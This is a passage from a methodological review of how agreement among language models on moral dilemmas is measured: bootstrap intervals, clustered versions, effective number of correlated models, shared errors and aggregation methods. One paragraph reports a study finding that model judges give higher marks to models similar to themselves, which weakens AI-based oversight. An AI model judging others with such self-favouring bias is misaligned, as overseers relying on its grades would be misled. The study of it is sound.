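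A single model's verdict can determine whether a case counts as disputed. Two of the 21 disputed cases come from pairs that present one dilemma in two wordings, and in both pairs the panel was unanimous on the other wording. The paper's consistency figures imply that only one model changed its verdict in each pair. Whether those dilemmas count as "contested" depends on which wording a researcher uses.

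Human votes show more directly whether people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum on everyday conflicts, with an average of 32 human judgements each. The researchers scored each dilemma by the share of people who gave the more common verdict, from 0.5 to 1. They then grouped the dilemmas by score into five bands of 323 or 324, so the most divided dilemmas count as much as the most settled ones in the overall averages.

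The researchers asked ten models for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" judgements from people with the share from models. The gap was small where people largely agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, it was about 0.34 for the GPT models, compared with 0.25 across all dilemmas. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced the gap to about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas and 0.22 overall.

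Some of this pattern follows from how the gap is calculated. A model that always chooses the human majority's answer has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95–5 and 0.45 when they split 55–45. A model that chose by coin toss would have a gap of only 0.05 on the 55–45 dilemma. The growing gap therefore shows that models answer one-sidedly where people are split, and the paper reports that even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict. The growing gap is not evidence that models reject the majority's view on divisive dilemmas.

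The 2025 preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that that verdict was usually "acceptable". Models that share such a default would agree with one another on the dilemmas that divide people.

Human votes are imperfect labels. With 32 votes, the standard error near an even split is about nine percentage points, almost the width of a band, so chance probably places many dilemmas in a neighbouring band. This blurs the comparison between bands, but it does not produce the spurious rise described above, because chance variation in the human votes is independent of chance variation in the models' runs. The voters were also all users of one English-language forum, and they judged the original posts, while the models judged versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers kept only the 7.2 percent of rewritten posts that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum, which may have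 changed the mix of dilemmas.

Labels from only a few raters are much less reliable. The three annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 when they chose an action from the description alone, and 0.36 after reading the likely consequences. When they judged which action would be better for the person described, regardless of whether it was right, kappa was 0.92. Carelessness would have lowered all three values, so the two low ones probably reflect real disagreement about what to do.

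The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about half of the dilemmas. The other half are not necessarily contested. If 80 percent of people favour one action, there is still a 48 percent chance that three randomly chosen raters will split 2–1. If people are evenly divided, there is a 25 percent chance that the three will be unanimous. Three votes per dilemma can therefore show that people disagree about some dilemmas in the set, but are too few to identify which ones.

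Researchers who want cases that divide models rather than people can select them using a different panel or an earlier run of the same panel. Using an earlier run keeps the focus on the models under study and removes the upper limit of 0.2 on alpha, because a case that was disputed in the first run can be unanimous in the second. Using a different panel also keeps the tested models' peculiarities from influencing the choice of cases, but it may miss dilemmas that divide only those models.

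### Intervals from resampled cases

Even a well-chosen set of cases is only one of many that a researcher could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The uncertainty in a result is then how much it would vary between draws.

The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this for a statistic such as alpha. The computer draws cases at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. Some cases appear several times and others not at all. The computer calculates the statistic for the new set, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the values. For Set A or Set B, with ten cases each, the bootstrap interval around the pairwise agreement of 0.80 runs from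 about 0.64 to 0.96.

Madur's interval for alpha is 0.70 to 0.86 with reasoning off and 0.70 to 0.87 with it on. Madur takes the overlap as a sign that the two modes are statistically indistinguishable, but overlap is a poor test when both results come from the same cases. It is better to calculate both alphas on each resampled set and look at the interval for their difference, as Madur does for the disputed cases. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because differences in difficulty between cases affect both results and largely cancel out. The two alphas differ by only 0.01, so a paired comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion.

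Bootstrap intervals can mislead when a set is small or one-sided. If five models were unanimous on all 21 cases in a set, every resampled set would be unanimous too, and the interval would run from 1 to 1. Yet a panel that splits on 13 percent of such cases would be unanimous on all 21 about one time in twenty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests adding an invented observation to the data as a remedy, so that the resampled sets vary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual standard error formulas, including the one for related questions, are also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

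### Several versions of one dilemma

The ordinary bootstrap also assumes that the cases are independent, but half of Madur's 100 cases are versions of another case in the set. These form ten pairs and ten groups of three, so there are at most 70 separate dilemmas. Two versions of one dilemma provide less information than two different dilemmas, because a model that approves of one version will usually approve of the other.

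The cluster bootstrap deals with this by drawing whole dilemmas and keeping all their versions together. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the versions within each dilemma, which generally gives wider intervals.

The effect of clustering depends on how alike the versions are. In Miller's examples, adjusting for clustering raised the standard error by 10 percent for one reading test and tripled it for another. It nearly doubled the standard error for a set of maths questions translated into several languages, which resembles a set of reworded dilemmas. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study that compares models' research proposals, found a smaller effect. Its 1,200 comparisons came in groups of six, and resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11 to 27 percent.

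Madur repeated the analysis of the 21 disputed cases with versions of the same dilemma grouped into one cluster. Three of the cases are versions of a dilemma about killing an abuser, so there were 19 clusters. The interval for the change in alpha was almost the same, and the p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.038. The published interval for the full set is not adjusted for clustering. Judging by which versions were disputed, the adjustment would widen it by perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

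### Models outside the panel

All these intervals describe how the results might vary with other cases but the same models. They do not cover a different sample of models, data sets or prompts, a limit that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes for its own bootstrap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also makes this distinction. Its statistical model treats questions as random draws from a population but the language models as fixed, so the results apply only to those models.

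In the Reddit study of seven older models, the average alpha between pairs was −0.13, but it was 0.14 without Mistral and Llama 2. A bootstrap interval over the more than 10,000 posts would be very narrow around either figure and would not show that removing two models reverses the sign.

Resampling the models as well as the cases works badly for a small panel. Drawing five models with replacement from a panel of five almost always repeats at least one model, which agrees perfectly with its own copy. For Madur's panel, these repeats would raise average pairwise agreement from 0.90 to 0.92. Commercial models are also not a random sample from any clear population.

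A simpler check is to leave out one model at a time and recalculate. Of the 13 disputed cases with published votes, between 10 and 12 remain disputed whichever model is left out, so no single model is responsible for the result. A sixth model could still disagree on any of the 79 cases where these five agreed.

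## What agreement among models does and does not show

The five models in Madur's study come from five developers, and no single model accounts for the panel's disagreements. The models could still agree because of something they share. Developers train their models on much the same public text, use similar methods to make them helpful and inoffensive, and sometimes build new models from existing ones. A verdict shared by all five models is therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

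### How many independent models a panel is worth

One way to account for dependence among models is to calculate how many independent raters would provide as much information. Suppose m models estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The errors are unrelated when r is 0 and identical when r is 1.

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging m correlated estimates only multiplies it by (1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for n gives the effective number of models:

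effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Five models with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Models in the panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand models are worth fewer than two.

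The formula is exact for averages, but the reliability of a vote also depends on how the errors are related. Suppose five models answer factual yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, about 1 in 1,000 unanimous answers would be wrong. Now suppose all five repeat one shared answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. This makes r equal to 0.5, and 15 percent of unanimous answers are wrong, only slightly better than a single model's 20 percent. Other patterns of dependence with the same r can give a lower figure, such as 9 percent.

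### Errors on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure r when the correct answers are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.2 independent models.

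The measured correlation between models' errors probably exaggerates how many mistakes they share. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who gave every fair coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each toss, yet neither forecast would be mistaken. Some of the measured correlation must come from events nobody could have predicted.

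Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong answers, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Unrelated models can also match more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 60 percent of mistaken models choose one of three wrong answers and 20 percent choose each of the others, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 44 percent of the time.

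*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports similar behaviour among 37 models, which all failed the same 160 questions. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 percent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 percent. Where every model picked the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may sometimes be wrong.

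A shared developer explains only part of the overlap. In the study by Kim and colleagues, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Pairs of accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using one model from each developer is a sensible precaution but does not guarantee that the models are independent.

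Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. They studied 130 open models from 2024 or earlier, using questions that tested knowledge and problem-solving. Neither study shows that moral verdicts are converging.

Similarity also affects how models judge each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher when the questions were multiple choice and had a key, with 51 percent correct against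 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. If judges of moral responses have the same tendency, high agreement within a panel of related judges may partly reflect a shared preference for responses like their own.

### Why agreement alone cannot reveal the correlation

Goel and colleagues devised the coefficient chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to separate similar mistakes from shared accuracy. It has the same form as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

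Observed agreement uses each model's probabilities instead of its most likely answer. For each question, the calculation multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions, and it requires no answer key.

Chance agreement does require one. With two options, and with a and b as the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, it is:

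chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so CAPA subtracts more from their agreement. On two-option questions, CAPA equals the correlation between two models' errors if the models are equally accurate and each gives one definite answer. This correlation is the r in the effective-number formula.

Without a key, the same verdicts are compatible with very different values of r. Suppose that any two of five equally accurate models agree on 90 percent of two-option cases, about the level in Madur's study. The value of r then depends entirely on how accurate the models are:

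| Assumed accuracy of each model | Chance agreement | Implied r | Effective number of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.2 |

On contested moral cases nobody can say which row applies, and if a case has no single right answer, none of them does.

In Set A, all five models answered "impermissible" on cases 9 and 10. Both cases may describe something seriously wrong, or both may contain a word that makes all five models cautious because of their training. Adding more models with similar training would not help distinguish these explanations.

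Using human verdicts as an answer key can make models' errors look related even when their ratings are not. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and calculated each model's error as its rating minus a human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. But some correlation comes from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings. If the two models and the human all gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, the correlation between errors would still be 0.5. The same would happen with graded moral ratings.

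Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. Researchers can measure r on moral cases whose answers hardly anyone disputes, although r may differ on contested ones. They can also change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the options. If all five verdicts flip, the models share a bias.

Parts of CAPA can be used for moral verdicts. Its measure of observed agreement suits models that waver between answers, because it does not exaggerate small differences as majority verdicts do. Goel and colleagues chose not to base chance agreement on how often models give each answer, because "option A" means something different in every multiple-choice question. "Permissible" means the same thing in every case, so researchers studying moral verdicts can still calculate chance agreement from answer frequencies, as kappa does. Goel and colleagues provide versions of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa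 that work with probabilities, which measure how far the models' verdicts vary together, whatever the cause.

### Which models agree with which

A single agreement figure for a panel can hide groups of similar models. Suppose six models form two groups of three, with 95 percent agreement within each group and 60 percent between them. Mean pairwise agreement is 74 percent, the same as in a panel where every pair agrees 74 percent of the time. A matrix of pairwise agreement would distinguish the two panels. In the first panel, a researcher could drop two models from each group and lose little information.

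With more models, a matrix becomes hard to read, so researchers often use hierarchical clustering to sort it. The method groups the two most similar models, then keeps merging the most similar models or groups until only one group remains. It produces a tree of groups even from random verdicts, so the strength of the similarities matters more than the presence of groups.

Scherrer and colleagues applied this method in 2023 to models that had shown fairly consistent and clear preferences in MoralChoice's ambiguous cases. They correlated the models' probabilities of choosing a given action, pair by pair, and found two clusters. One contained only commercial models, from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI, while the other contained all the open models in the analysis and two commercial models from AI21 Labs.

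Within the commercial cluster, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 were especially close, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in the mixed cluster. All four favoured continuing a revolution that would cost lives but might free many people, and refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life, though many thoughtful people would choose differently in either case.

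Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the commercial models agreed because their developers had fine-tuned them on human preferences. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it, and the commercial models also differed from the open ones in size and training data. The 0.75 also cannot be used in the effective-number formula, which requires the correlation between errors. Verdicts can be highly correlated just because the models recognise the same differences between cases.

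In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) compared 39 models indirectly, asking each the same five moral questions 161 times. One question was whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each time, the model chose from 100 combinations of answers that forced different trade-offs between the questions. Seven models chose consistently enough to pass a statistical test at the 5 percent level.

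Seror then mixed random portions of the seven models' choices 500 times, each time sorting the models into types whose combined choices could have come from a single set of preferences. The similarity of two models is the share of mixtures in which they had the same type. It ranged from 24 to 48 percent and averaged 30 percent. Similarity does not measure how often two models gave the same verdict, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often models with unrelated choices would be sorted into the same type.

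Seror's networks also depend heavily on how similar two models must be to count as linked. At a cut-off of 25 percent similarity, six of the seven models were all linked to one another. At 35 percent, neither Llama model had any links, while Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5-110B remained connected. The two Llama models fell short of this cut-off with each other despite having the same developer, perhaps because one was about 70 times the size of the other. Seror thinks the models' similarities may come from regularities in their training data.

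The models in both studies are now old, so the groupings are out of date. In Madur's newer panel, Cohen's kappa was well above 0.5 for almost every pair of models, and about 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. That panel's matrix shows no sharp division into groups, so summarizing agreement with a single figure loses less information.

### Weighting models by their estimated reliability

A majority vote counts every model equally. Researchers sometimes try to give reliable models more weight, even without an answer key. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with 42,501 summarised dilemmas from Reddit. Each model rated, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was under each of five moral theories.

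Their method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label under each theory, either acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model's scores cluster around one value for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour. It begins with guesses of 0.8 and 0.2 for these values, then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimates for all the models to calculate the probability that each hidden label is "acceptable".
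2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the average and spread of each model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

The process stops when the estimates settle. In a panel of four, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 for acceptable behaviour and 0.42 for unacceptable behaviour, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Llama's scores separated the two kinds of behaviour less clearly, so they had less influence on the result.

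If a model gives a plain verdict and is right 90 percent of the time, its verdict multiplies the odds of that answer by 9 (0.9/0.1). A verdict from a model that is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). One 90 percent model would therefore outweigh five 60 percent models that disagreed with it, since their combined factor is about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

#### The random-rater test

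To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added an imaginary model that scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. They measured how well each model matched the consensus with an F1 score, on which 100 is a perfect match. When they averaged the scores to form the consensus, the random model matched it better than any of the four real models did, with F1 scores of 72 to 81 across the five theories. With their own method, the random model's F1 scores fell to between 42 and 56, and the real models' scores barely changed.

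The test shows that the method can ignore pure noise, but the mean was an easy baseline to beat. Real models mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale, while the random rater always gave an extreme one. With a threshold of 0.5, the random rater decided the averaged verdict whenever the other four scores averaged between 0.375 and 0.625. In a majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts, a random fifth model would matter only when the other four were tied.

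A harder test would add copies of a real model. The calculation treats the models as independent once the hidden label is known, so it multiplies their evidence. If five models are each right 80 percent of the time and all agree, the calculation gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, that their answer is right. If all five were copies of one model, the odds should be only 4 to 1. Copies also always agree with one another, so the method would tend to assign them high reliability and enough weight to dominate the consensus.

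#### One hidden answer or several defensible ones

Yuan and colleagues say they seek coherence rather than correctness because social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They use the consensus as a point of reference and do not claim it is true. But the calculation gives each dilemma one hidden label per theory, which affects the result when a panel is divided.

Suppose 100 independent models split 60–40, and the method assigns each an accuracy of 60 percent. The majority's 20 extra votes give odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, so the method gives the majority answer a probability above 99.9 percent. That result is sound if the question has one right answer and the minority got it wrong, but if the models hold two defensible views, the method turns a fairly even split into near certainty. Assuming a single right answer can also make a model look unreliable merely because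 it consistently applies a minority view.

Scoring each theory separately reduces this problem, since an action in a dilemma can be acceptable under one theory and unacceptable under another. Some of the problem remains, because people who accept the same theory also disagree about how to apply it. A method that allowed for several groups of raters, each with its own set of answers, would suit contested cases better.

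A comparison with human ratings of 400 dilemmas also suggests that the models' consensus matches human judgement least often where people are unsure. When people rated a dilemma as totally moral or totally immoral, the consensus matched their verdict 78 percent of the time for utilitarianism and 68 percent for deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties. Across all 400 dilemmas, the figures were 61 and 56 percent, so they must have been lower on the less clear dilemmas alone.

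In one example, an uncle gave his nephews a games console, then traded it for furniture after they neglected school and ignored repeated warnings. Groups of annotators from Asia and from Europe found his behaviour acceptable under both theories, but the combined verdict of four models was "unacceptable". Yuan and colleagues suggest that such verdicts can offer a valuable alternative perspective. The verdicts might equally reflect a shared bias, and the models' agreement gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

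### Agreement on a verdict and agreement on the reasons

Models that share a verdict may still justify it differently. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three frontier models agreed on 91.2% of verdicts. Machidon and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models chose from fixed lists. For two parts of the benchmark, raters could select any number of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

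The measure for these selections is Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both raters selected divided by the number at least one of them selected. If one rater chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/3. The last two rows of the table use ordinary pairwise agreement because raters had to choose a single reason.

| Reasons compared | People with one another | Frontier models with one another | Open models with one another | People with models |
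|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The drop from 0.912 to 0.687 or 0.478 overstates the difference between agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons. A verdict has two possible values, whereas ten principles allow more than 1,000 combinations. The verdict figure also covers all 500 items, while the figures for reasons each cover only one part of the benchmark. In addition, none of the overlaps corrects for chance. In the commonsense cases, harm made up 41 percent of people's choices and respect 18 percent. Two people who each named one principle at random at those rates would match at least 20 percent of the time. The frontier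 models' overlap of 0.687 is far above that level, but the overlap of 0.350 between people and models is much closer to it.

People also disagreed with one another about reasons. On deontology cases, the overlap in reasons between people and models was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.265 among people. The frontier models stand out mainly for how similar their reasons were to one another. These shared reasons, like their shared verdicts, could come from a common source.

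People and models also differed systematically. In one item, someone refuses to pay a road toll in cash because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model chose "morally wrong" as the main reason. Across the deontology items, frontier models chose that label 57 percent of the time, while people chose "irrelevant" most often. The models may have been judging the whole situation instead of the excuse, or they may favour the label "morally wrong". Giving the same reasons different names would help to tell which.

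#### Changes of framework

A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so Machidon and colleagues treat the selections as reasons that a model expresses, not as evidence of how it reached its answer. Another reason for caution is that when Madur switched on reasoning mode, the ethical framework that models named for their own answers changed more often than their verdicts did.

| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
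|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |

Some of these changes would have occurred even if the mode had stayed the same. Models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, and their frameworks were less stable between identical runs. Depending on the model and mode, the named framework varied across three runs on 4 to 22 of the 100 cases, while the verdict varied on at most seven. For a model whose framework varied on 22 cases, three new runs would produce a different majority framework on about 11 of them if the model chose two frameworks equally often, and on about three if it chose one framework nine times in ten. Madur's comparison therefore shows that the framework labels are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from reasoning.

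Madur also checked whether the framework each model named matched the reasoning text that developers make available. He counted the words associated with each framework in that text and selected the framework with the most. It matched the model's own label in 90 to 92 percent of responses for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58 percent for GPT-5.5 and 24 percent for Claude.

The low figure for Claude is weak evidence, because only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words Madur counted. The high figures are not conclusive either, because the prompt listed the frameworks by name, and a model discussing which to choose would naturally use those words. The developers also released different kinds of material, from full reasoning to short summaries.

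Matching verdicts and reasons may still have a common origin. In the classic trolley problem, all five models answered that diverting the trolley was permissible, and all five labelled that answer utilitarian. Madur points out that textbooks and blogs discuss such cases at length and that this material is almost certainly in the models' training data. The models may have learned the usual answer together with its usual justification. New dilemmas with no standard answer would be a better test, though the models could still be applying what they learned from the same books.
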